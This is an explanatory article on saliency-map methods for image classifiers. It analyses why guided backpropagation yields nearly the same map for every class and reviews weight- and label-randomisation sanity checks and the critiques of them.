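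The properties a heat map needs depend on what the user wants to claim. Completeness matters to someone who wants to say that a lesion accounts for 60% of a score, or to explain an insurance premium computed from a person's credit record, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Someone comparing the maps of two networks needs implementation invariance, because without it the maps may differ even when the networks compute the same function. A developer who only wants to know where to look next can do without either property, as long as they then check what the map suggests.

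## Why does guided backpropagation draw nearly the same picture for every class?

Functions with one or two inputs and hand-picked weights exposed other faults of guided backpropagation, but in full-sized networks the most noticeable fault is that its maps barely change from class to class. Nie and colleagues gave a trained VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and made maps for the highest-scoring class and two classes picked at random. The plain gradient changed greatly between classes, but guided backpropagation and DeconvNet produced almost the same image of the cat each time. They argue that both methods largely reconstruct the input image. They derive this for networks with random weights, and support it for trained networks with a looser argument and experiments.

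### What the forward pass leaves behind

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, had already noticed that the choice of class hardly affects the picture. A backward pass depends on the unit it starts from, such as the score for "tabby", and on a record of which ReLUs were on and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window during the forward pass. Using AlexNet and a photograph of a house, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept this record fixed and started from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random non-negative mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly in the deeper layers.

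The record can have this effect because it contains so much information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's output plus parts of the record. The error was 36% lower with the pooling positions than with the ReLU states, and 46% lower with both. They compare the record to the phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phase gives the position of each wave but not its strength, and an image rebuilt from the correct phases and random strengths still shows the original's edges.

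The plain gradient uses the same record, yet its picture looks like static. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared eight ways of running a network in reverse, and only those with a backward ReLU, which blocks negative signals, produced clear edges. The edges appeared even without the pooling positions.

### Opposite classes, similar maps

A small example shows how blocking negative signals can produce nearly the same picture for different classes. A patch has two pixels with values (2, 1), and eight filters point in eight directions around a circle: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and so on. A filter fires if its dot product with the patch is positive, and four of them do. The weights for "dog" are the exact negatives of the weights for "cat", so whatever raises one score lowers the other.

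| | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of filter (1, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| Weight of filter (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Weight of filter (1, 1) | −2 | 2 |
| Weight of filter (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

The plain gradients for "cat" and "dog" are exact opposites, as they should be. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive weights, so it uses two filters for "cat" and the other two for "dog". The results still point in nearly the same direction, close to that of the patch. Every filter that fired has a positive dot product with the patch, and so does any positively weighted sum of those filters.

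The example may also help explain a disagreement about the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as observing that the plain gradient is very sensitive to the class, but Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that it, like guided backpropagation, depends only weakly on the chosen class. Both claims can be right, depending on how one compares the maps. The gradients for "cat" and "dog" above have opposite signs but are large at the same pixel. The usual display shows absolute values, which makes the two maps identical.

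### The derivation for random weights

Theorem 1 of Nie and colleagues extends this to a network with many random filters. The network has an input, one convolutional layer with ReLUs, and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. Write $y_j$ for the $j$-th patch of the image $x$, $w_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ filters, and $V_{ijk}$ for the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to class $k$. The score of class $k$ is

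$$f_k(x) = \sum_j \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_{ijk}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top y_j)$$

and guided backpropagation computes the following for patch $j$:

$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ijk})\;\mathbb{1}[w_i^\top y_j > 0]\;w_i$$

The map has each $g_j$ at the position of its patch, with values added where patches overlap. All the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$.

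With many filters, the sum is close to $N$ times the average of a single term. Since $V$ and $w$ are independent, that average is the product of two simpler averages.

1. The backward ReLU turns every negative $V_{ijk}$ into zero. The average of what remains is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive and the same for every class. The class $k$ appears nowhere else in the formula for $g_j$.
2. The forward ReLU keeps only the filters that point towards the patch, about half of them. For every such filter that leans to one side of the patch's direction, another is equally likely to lean to the opposite side, so the sideways parts cancel. The part along the patch is always positive and survives. The average is $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$, where $\lVert y_j \rVert$ is the length of the patch as a vector.

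Multiplying the two gives

$$g_j \approx \frac{N c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}$$

So each patch of the map is a rescaled copy of the same patch of the image. If all patches have roughly the same length, the rescaling is the same everywhere. Away from the border, every pixel lies in the same number of patches. The overlapping copies then add up to a multiple of the image $x$, so the map is the image after normalisation.

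Nie and colleagues use $c\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for both averages, which is the average over only the positive half of the distribution. This is twice the correct value, because the other half of the weights contribute zeros. The product of the two averages is therefore four times too large, but the theorem is unaffected because normalising the map removes any common factor.

Patches in real photographs differ in length, since a bright, high-contrast patch is longer than a faint one. The map at each pixel is then the pixel's value times the sum of $1/\lVert y_j \rVert$ over the patches that contain it. This is still a version of the photograph, but with faint areas strengthened relative to strong ones. The sum doesn't depend on the class either, so unequal lengths make the copy less exact but don't make it depend on the class.

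### Noise from the plain gradient

The plain gradient has $V_{ijk}$ where guided backpropagation has $\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ijk})$. Because $V_{ijk}$ averages to zero, each term of the plain gradient does too, so the patch cancels out and only random scatter around zero remains. In guided backpropagation, the copy of the patch grows in proportion to $N$ and the scatter only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$, so more filters give a cleaner picture. The plain gradient is scatter however many filters there are, and Nie and colleagues accordingly describe it as Gaussian noise in their Theorem 2.

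In a random network, each class has different random weights, so each class's gradient map is a different noise picture. The maps are "class-sensitive" in that they differ, but they contain no information about any class because the network has learned nothing. A large difference between two maps therefore doesn't by itself count in a method's favour.

Nie and colleagues expect trained weights, which are not random, to push the gradient towards pixels that matter to the class. But the gradient maps of trained networks remain noisy. Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to irrelevant features that happen to be active, so the ReLU lets their gradients through.

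Theorem 2 also describes DeconvNet's map as noise. In this network, the map can't show the image because it doesn't depend on which filters fired. It is a sum of filters weighted by $\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ijk})$, which doesn't involve the input $x$, so it would be the same for any photograph.

With max-pooling, DeconvNet begins to copy the image too. On the way back, a pooling layer passes the signal only to the position that had the largest activation in its window. Activations after a ReLU are zero or positive, so that position is usually one where the filter fired. The pooling record therefore has much the same effect as the forward ReLU test, which DeconvNet lacks. This fits with Springenberg and colleagues' finding that DeconvNet stopped producing recognisable structure when they removed max-pooling from their network.

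The substitute is imperfect because max pooling still selects one of the zeros if no position in a window fired, and if several fired, all but one lose their signal. So DeconvNet can't recover the image exactly, however many filters the network has. Nie and colleagues suggest that this may cause the odd texture in its pictures.

### Why small filters matter

Larger filters require a larger number of filters for a clear copy. If each filter has $p$ weights, the distance between the average of $N$ random filters and its expected value is about $\sqrt{p/N}$, in units of the weights' standard deviation. Reducing this error to $\varepsilon$ therefore requires about $p/\varepsilon^2$ filters. Nie and colleagues obtain the same dependence from a theorem in statistics, up to smaller factors. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires about 2,700 filters. A fully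 connected unit on a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 weights, so the same accuracy would require about 15 million units.

To test this, Nie and colleagues built a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels and a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, and gave both networks the photograph of the tabby cat. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat on the convolutional network and noise on the fully connected one. The plain gradient and DeconvNet produced noise on both. When max-pooling was added to the convolutional network, DeconvNet also produced a recognisable cat, but the other two methods' pictures did not change.

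They then varied the size of both networks. The convolutional network's picture became steadily clearer as the number of filters increased from 8 to 16, 32 and 64. The fully connected network's picture also improved between 5,000 and 70,000 units, but at 70,000 it was still worse than the convolutional network's picture with 64 filters.

That last comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of small filters. Nie and colleagues had to shrink the photograph to 64 × 64 pixels for the fully connected network, because the full-sized version needed too much computation. At that size a unit has 12,288 weights, and the formula gives an error of about 0.4 for 70,000 units. With 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights, the error is about 1.5 for each patch, but each pixel lies in about twelve overlapping patches, which reduces its error to roughly 0.4 as well. The two pictures should therefore be about equally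 noisy pixel by pixel, and the small one may look worse partly because it has fewer pixels for the eye to average over. Small filters still have an advantage, because the fully connected network needs about a thousand times as many units to reach the same error.

### Deep and trained networks

For deep random networks, Nie and colleagues argue that the signal arriving at the first convolutional layer again resembles independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. This signal can then replace $V_{ijk}$, and the rest of the derivation still holds. Their proof assumes that no single weight has much influence on whether a unit fires, which is reasonable when each unit has thousands of inputs. In the experiment, guided backpropagation on a random VGG-16 reproduced every fine detail of the photograph.

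On the trained VGG-16, much of the background disappears. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the trained filters, which no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain wall may not activate any of them, which leaves nothing to rebuild it from. Later layers remove more patches in the same way. They therefore call the result partial image recovery. Nie and colleagues also compared guided backpropagation with a simple edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left. The pictures looked alike at first glance, but the edge detector kept background edges that guided backpropagation left out.

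This accounts for the missing background, but the remaining picture could still differ between classes. To argue that it doesn't, Nie and colleagues look at the first fully connected layer of the trained VGG-16. They picked two of its 4,096 neurons at random and plotted the weights feeding each one as a histogram. The two histograms looked like nearly identical narrow Gaussians. From this they infer that guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture, $F_{\text{conv}}(x)$, whichever neuron of that layer it starts from. A class score sends only non-negative signals into the layer, so its map is a weighted sum of near-identical pictures:

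$$s_k(x) \approx F_{\text{conv}}(x)$$

The class $k$ has dropped out again.

This step is much weaker than the theorem. A histogram shows how many weights have each value but not where they are. A neuron with weights 1, 0, 0 and another with weights 0, 0, 1 have the same histogram but respond to different inputs. For the pictures to agree, the positive weights must also be spread roughly at random over the feature maps, so that they average out as in the derivation. Two histograms can't show this, and the spread could be different in another network. So for trained networks, the claim that the class makes almost no difference depends on experiments.

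### Measurements on trained networks

In the most informative of these experiments, Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left all later layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, guided backpropagation removed more of the background. Once they had loaded the weights up to the start of the last convolutional block, loading the rest made almost no difference. So the classifier head, which distinguishes one class from another, had hardly any effect on the picture.

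They also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the others trained. Randomising the first layer made the picture blurry. Randomising a layer in the third block left the picture clean but brought back much of the background, while randomising one in the fifth block left it clean and free of background. Other researchers have turned this kind of randomisation into a standard test, and Sarpong and Commey regard the result as one of the strongest empirical criticisms of guided backpropagation.

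To measure the effect of the class directly, Nie and colleagues made maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and computed the distance between the two maps. On average, the plain gradient's maps were much further apart than those of guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. This was true in a trained VGG-16 and also in a random one, where the gradient's maps are only noise. The small distances for guided backpropagation are therefore more informative than the large distances for the gradient.

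*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) measured the correlation between maps for different classes. For 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, it compared the map for the class VGG-16 scored highest with the map for the class it scored lowest. For one photograph, these classes were a corgi and a black widow spider. Since the photograph contains no spider, the two maps should have little in common, and their correlation should be near zero. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer tested. Grad-CAM and a version of the gradient that keeps its signs gave negative correlations, so places that raised one class's score tended to lower the other's.

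*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) made the same comparison with two datasets and two networks, and guided backpropagation had the worst class sensitivity of the methods tested. In one example, the maps for "cat", the most likely class, and "bed", the least likely, were almost identical. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* described guided backpropagation and DeconvNet as not class-discriminative.

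Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the maps from guided backpropagation and DeconvNet stayed almost the same. They take this as further evidence of image recovery, since the photograph had barely changed but the classification had. The result fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the comparisons between classes, because the attack changes the network's internal activity as well as its classification, and a noisy map would change under almost any disturbance.

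The theory also fits ResNet-50, though less closely. ResNet-50 is a deeper network with shortcuts around its layers. Its pictures were generally similar to those for VGG-16, but had an additional grid-like texture. Nie and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts cause this texture and leave the analysis to future work.

### The case for the maps

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept that guided backpropagation produces maps resembling the input, but dispute that this makes the maps uninformative. They object that earlier theories each explain a single odd behaviour and do little to explain why the methods work as well as they do. Their own theory covers a family of methods, including guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, that filter out negative signals during the backward pass.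 They call this the negative filtering rule. The layer below then receives a positive combination of the weights of active neurons, which aligns with the input that activated them, as in the example with the cat and dog scores.

Their version of the theorem drops the Gaussian distribution and requires only that the weights be isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. This is enough for the sideways parts in the derivation to cancel. Zheng and colleagues contrast weights on a ring with uniform weights, and the difference can be calculated in two dimensions. Filters on a ring all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. They aren't Gaussian, but the average of those that fire on the patch (2, 1) points exactly along the patch. If each weight is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the filters fill a square, and more of them point towards the corners than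 towards the sides. The average then points along (2.75, 1), about 7 degrees off. Isotropy therefore makes the copy exact, but this departure from it changes the direction only slightly.

Zheng and colleagues also describe how the alignment passes down from layer to layer. Suppose the signal arriving at a layer already resembles that layer's activations. Then the filters that fired most strongly also get the largest coefficients. For Gaussian weights the average term becomes

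$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top y)\,w\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,y$$

which is proportional to the patch itself and no longer to $y/\lVert y \rVert$. In that case the copy doesn't even require patches of equal length. The proof by Nie and colleagues for deep networks ignores this effect, because it treats the firing of a unit as independent of each weight feeding it. Including the effect makes the copying stronger, which supports their conclusion.

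Alignment also offers an explanation for why the maps survive randomisation. When random filters replace a layer's own, the new filters that fire on a patch still average to something that resembles the patch just as well. Removing filters has a different effect because nothing replaces them. On Zheng and colleagues' account, a map can therefore be insensitive to randomising the weights and still depend on the network's neurons. The experiment with 8 to 64 filters is consistent with this, since the picture was poorer with fewer filters.

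Removing filters degrades the map, so the map depends on the network to some extent, but this doesn't show that it depends much on the decision. To show that, the damage to the map would have to track the damage to the class score, so that removing filters important to "tabby" degrades the map for "tabby" more than the map for "bed". The comparisons between classes suggest that this is unlikely.

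Zheng and colleagues make the more modest claim that the maps show the input information the network uses, not how important each pixel is. There is good evidence for a version of this. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to cut out the main object in 4,276 photographs, with a standard segmentation program to clean up the result. Guided backpropagation on VGG-16 put 83.3% of pixels on the correct side of the outline, compared with 79.0% for a fixed blob in place of the map and 76.5% for DeconvNet. Fewer than half of the 445 categories in the photographs were among the classes the network had learned. The map evidently contains something the network learned about telling objects from backgrounds. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it picks out whatever foreground object the network detects, regardless of which class the map is computed for.

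"Uses" is still too strong a word, because the map shows information that reached active neurons, whether or not the network used it for its answer. In the small counterexamples of the previous section, guided backpropagation ignored an input that changed the output and credited one that had no effect. The random VGG-16 is a more realistic example. Its map contained every detail of the cat, which reflects how those details passed through the network's active units, but an untrained network doesn't use a cat's whiskers to recognise it.

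### What remains of the original use

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation to visualise the features that a network learns, so its insensitivity to class does not necessarily defeat that purpose. The earlier experiment with the house photograph raises a more serious objection, because if starting from a different unit gives nearly the same picture, the picture reveals little about the unit. This problem is worst in deep layers, where people most want help interpreting units because a unit there could represent almost anything.

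Mahendran and Vedaldi also point out that the usual procedure can hide this. Following Zeiler and Fergus, a researcher first searches a large collection for the images that excite a unit most, then applies the backward method to those images. If a unit's top images all contain dog faces, the pictures will show dog faces. But the search has already linked the unit to dog faces, and another unit might have given the same pictures for the same images. The area a picture covers can also mislead, because it depends largely on how much of the image the unit is connected to. A unit in the last pooling layer gives a picture of a limited area even in a network with random weights.

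A researcher can check whether a picture matches its unit because of the choice of image by computing the picture for a second, unrelated unit on the same image. If the two pictures look the same, the choice of image explains the match. The check takes one more backward pass and also works for class scores.

This matters most in practice for Guided Grad-CAM, because the stripes in its picture for "tiger cat" come from guided backpropagation, which would have drawn them for "boxer" as well. Finding out whether the stripes affected the "tiger cat" score requires changing them in the image and computing the score again.

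## Do the maps change when the network's weights are randomised?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed checking a heat map by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and computing the map again for the same image and class. With random weights, the network can no longer recognise anything. If the map for "tiger cat" still looks the same, it didn't depend on what the network had learned, so it can't explain how the network recognised the cat.

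Adebayo and colleagues base their reasoning on what they call invariances, which are changes to a network or its training data that leave the map the same. Whether an invariance matters depends on the task. A developer cannot find faults in the learned weights using a map that would be the same with any weights. Such a map may still reflect the network's architecture, since even an untrained convolutional network processes images in a structured way, but then it is useful only for questions that can be answered from the architecture alone.

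### Three randomisation tests

In the cascading test, Adebayo and colleagues randomise the network's top layer, which outputs the class scores, and compute the map. They then randomise the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and continue until no learned weights remain. In the single-layer test, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the rest trained, as Nie and colleagues also did.

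The label test randomises the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. A network can only do this by memorising the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these diagnoses produces the same map as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

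The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, which was trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 steps. The experiments also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, each trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The label test used only the small networks.

They measured the similarity between the old and new maps in several ways:

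- Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated maps. They computed it once with the signs of the values and once without.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, the spread and the pattern of values in small windows.
- A third measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

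As a check, they compared maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all the similarities came out within 0.005 of zero.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as more layers were randomised from the top down, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed "no change regardless of model degradation", and randomising one layer at a time gave the same result. In another example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random network.

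This result was partly due to a programming error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) got different maps for guided backpropagation and confirmed that a bug in the earlier code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The bug may also have affected the X-ray example, since that network's early layers were random too. "No change regardless" is therefore too strong, and also conflicts with Nie and colleagues' finding that randomising only the first layer blurs the picture. But Sixt and colleagues found with corrected code that guided backpropagation's maps stay the same when the last layer is randomised. The main objection still holds, because the last layer turns the network's features into separate scores for "tiger cat" and "boxer".

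Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, gave mixed results. Both multiply gradients by the image, and the outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, so a viewer could easily mistake a random network for a trained one. The rank correlation between the original and randomised maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but when signs were included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues reproduced the visual effect by multiplying an image by random numbers, which left the image recognisable. This is easiest to see with MNIST, where the background is zero and stays zero whatever multiplies it.

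In the label test, the plain gradient changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps also changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit. A person who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels would probably have found it reasonable.

### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. The most similar ones came from guided backpropagation and its variants, which were also the least sensitive to randomisation.

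People can easily mistake an edge detector's output for an explanation. In a photograph of a bird, an edge detector outlines the bird, which is where most people expect the evidence for "bird" to be. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in such cases.

They also explain why convolutional networks tend to produce edges, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$. The network slides the filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i,j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

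$$\frac{\partial\, l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $l$ is the network's output. The gradient thus depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are on. In a uniform area, either all of them are on or all are off. If the weights add up to 3, say, the gradient is 3 throughout a uniform area where the filter fires and 0 throughout one where it doesn't. Other values appear only where some of the nine are on and others off, which happens where the image changes.

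However, this is the plain gradient, which passes the randomisation tests in deep networks, so a resemblance to an edge detector is not enough to reject a method. A network may really rely on edges, and then a correct map should show them. Randomisation can distinguish this case from one where the method shows edges regardless of what the network has learned, which looking at the map can't do.

### Why Grad-CAM fails on one measure

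One of Adebayo and colleagues' graphs conflicts with their conclusion that Grad-CAM passes this test. Measured by SSIM on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. These three methods had the highest similarity scores, so by that measure Grad-CAM fails along with the other two.

A likely reason is the way SSIM treats smooth pictures. For a window in one map and the same window in the other, it is the product of a factor $L$ for the average values and a factor $P$ for the patterns:

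$$L = \frac{c_1 + 2mn}{c_1 + m^2 + n^2}, \qquad P = \frac{c_2 + 2r}{c_2 + u + v}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the means of the two windows, $u$ and $v$ their variances, $r$ their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. Suppose the two windows have the same mean, so $L$ is 1, and their patterns are unrelated, so $r$ is 0. For maps with values between −1 and 1, $c_2$ is usually 0.0036.

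| | Variance in each window | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated smooth maps | 0.0001 | 0.95 |
| Two unrelated noisy maps | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Inception v3's last feature maps have 8 × 8 cells, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map is about 37 pixels wide after enlargement. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM windows 5 pixels wide. A Grad-CAM map hardly varies within such a window, and the SSIM is 1 where both maps are blank. A high SSIM between two Grad-CAM maps may therefore mean only that both are smooth and have large blank areas.

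The bottom row of the table weakens the case for the methods that pass. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that, among maps whose covariance isn't negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Pure noise has zero covariance with everything, so a method that ignores the network and displays new random noise each time gets an almost perfect result. They prove the same for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so switching to either measure doesn't help.

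Plain gradient maps are noisy, and Binder and colleagues argue that this is partly why they do so well on the randomisation test. Low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation can come from the change in the weights or from noise already in the maps, and the test can't distinguish the two. A useful control would compare maps from two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If those maps differ as much as maps from a trained and a random network, low similarity is little evidence that the maps depend on what the network learned.

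### Signals that end up pointing the same way

Sixt and colleagues investigated why some maps hardly depend on the later layers. They studied guided backpropagation and other methods that replace the gradient with another rule for passing a signal down the network. Most of the other methods were versions or close relatives of layer-wise relevance propagation. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs, and also tested a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

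In the cascading test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, one group of methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even when some convolutional layers were random. These methods also gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen one. For the other methods, the maps for the two classes had an SSIM of 0.4 to 0.8.

Since SSIM is a questionable measure, their more useful test compares the signals themselves:

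1. Run the image through the trained network and choose a layer.
2. Replace the signal that arrives at this layer on the way back with random numbers, and pass it down to the first layer by the method's usual rule.
3. Do the same with a second set of random numbers.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two results. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

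If the cosine is 1, the signal from the layers above can only change the overall strength of the map or flip its sign. Normalising the map for display removes any difference in strength. Sixt and colleagues used five random signals for each image. Guided backpropagation and nearly all the other modified rules reached a cosine of at least 0.99. DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation equivalent to gradient times input did not.

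For some of the rules, they also proved that this must happen in a deep enough network. The z⁺ rule, which several forms of relevance propagation use, splits a unit's credit among the inputs that contributed positively to it. Passing a signal down one layer therefore multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries, and passing it down many layers multiplies it by a product of such matrices. They proved that, as layers are added, this product approaches a matrix of rank 1, whose columns all point in the same direction.

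Suppose every layer uses the matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2). A signal for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and a signal for "dog" as (0, 1), so after any number of layers they are the first and second columns of the product of those layers' matrices.

| Layers | Signal for "cat" | Signal for "dog" | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |
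| 4 | (41, 40) | (40, 41) | 0.9997 |

The two signals began at right angles, and after four layers they are almost the same. Each new column is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the angle between the outermost columns cannot grow. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. For example, a matrix with the columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) rotates every signal by the same angle, so two signals at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers.

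The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. It describes an infinite product, but in simulations with layers the size of VGG-16's, products of matrices without negative entries converged to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutions slow the convergence because each filter mixes only neighbouring positions.

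The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which sets negative signals to zero but then multiplies by the trained weights, many of which are negative. The zeroing also depends on the incoming signal, so there is no fixed matrix for each layer. Sixt and colleagues say that this leads to a different kind of failure and cite Nie and colleagues' analysis of image recovery. Their own case against the method is based on their measurements.

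Still, an experiment with DeepLIFT suggests that the failures are related. DeepLIFT handles positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other as they propagate back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this influence, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

They didn't test Grad-CAM, but they argue that it avoids this problem because it doesn't modify the gradient. Guided Grad-CAM avoids it only partly, because it gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation. It should behave like a similar mixture that they did test, which used a rule that doesn't converge in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and a rule that does in the convolutional layers. When the weights were randomised, the maps from this mixture changed mainly by getting brighter in some places and dimmer in others, while the details stayed the same. So a moderate change in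 a map doesn't show that its details depend on the later layers.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) agree that a map must depend on the network, but dispute that the tests showed guided backpropagation fails this requirement. An MNIST image contains only a digit. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same because there is nothing else to respond to. The maps would then be similar because of the images, even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld suspect the same problem with ImageNet, where the object is usually alone and in the middle.

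They describe this as confounding. The choice of task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so a test with only one kind of task can't isolate the effect of the network on the map. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should look somewhere that a random network has no reason to prefer:

- They deleted the bottom half of half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete.
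- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST images. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One picture always came from a group of five classes that determined the label, and the other from a group of five that the network had to ignore. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it reached an accuracy of about 77%.

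Guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks on all three tasks. In the example pairs, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

Their evidence is a set of example pictures without similarity scores, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that training removes much of the background, and with the later reply that the maps depend on which filters are active.

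But the new tasks don't address the objection about classes. Each pair contains only one object that the network has to classify, so the network can learn to suppress baboons whatever the answer is. A harder test would put an espresso and a banana in the same image and compute a map for each. Yona and Greenfeld also compared the trained network with a completely random one, but that comparison doesn't show whether the map depends on the last layers. The comparisons by Sixt and colleagues do test the effect of the class and the last layers, and they still count against guided backpropagation.

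The choice of network can also matter. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on three networks that find and name several objects in a picture. On a scale they devised for changes in the map, guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0, 5 with SSD and 1 with Faster R-CNN. They conclude that success depends more on the network than on the method.

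That conclusion doesn't follow for guided backpropagation. As Padmanabhan and colleagues note, EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to modify, so the method acts like the plain gradient. The score of 7 is therefore for the plain gradient. With Faster R-CNN, the random network produced a checkerboard pattern, which also raised the SSIM. They looked at only 15 images. Their summary that all methods pass also seems to contradict their remark that Faster R-CNN fails.

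### Should a correct map change?

Binder and colleagues began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient under randomisation, but much better when they blurred the regions each map highlighted and measured how far the probability of the class fell. Besides the effect of noise, they give three reasons why a good map might survive randomisation of the top layers.

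If the unchanged lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, the layers above them can't either. A correct map must therefore leave that part dark before and after the upper layers are randomised. In one photograph, the surface of a lake stayed dark in this way.

Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one activation is ten times as large as another and both feed into a unit with random weights. The smaller one contributes more in the same direction only if its weight is at least ten times as large, which by their formula has a probability of about 3%. Nine such small activations together outweigh the large one only about 9% of the time. So the places where a trained network is most active will usually still contribute most after the layers above are randomised.

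The remaining reason applies to networks with shortcuts, such as ResNets. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34, and the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores because much of the signal bypassed the random layer. Since the network still behaved much as before, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

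These arguments don't excuse guided backpropagation in the most important case, when the whole last layer of VGG-16 is randomised. No shortcut goes around that layer, so the class scores change. A map of the evidence for "cat" over "dog" should therefore change too, although a map of what the image contains may reasonably stay much the same. The arguments do explain why the correct amount of change is unknown, and why a method whose maps change more isn't necessarily better. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

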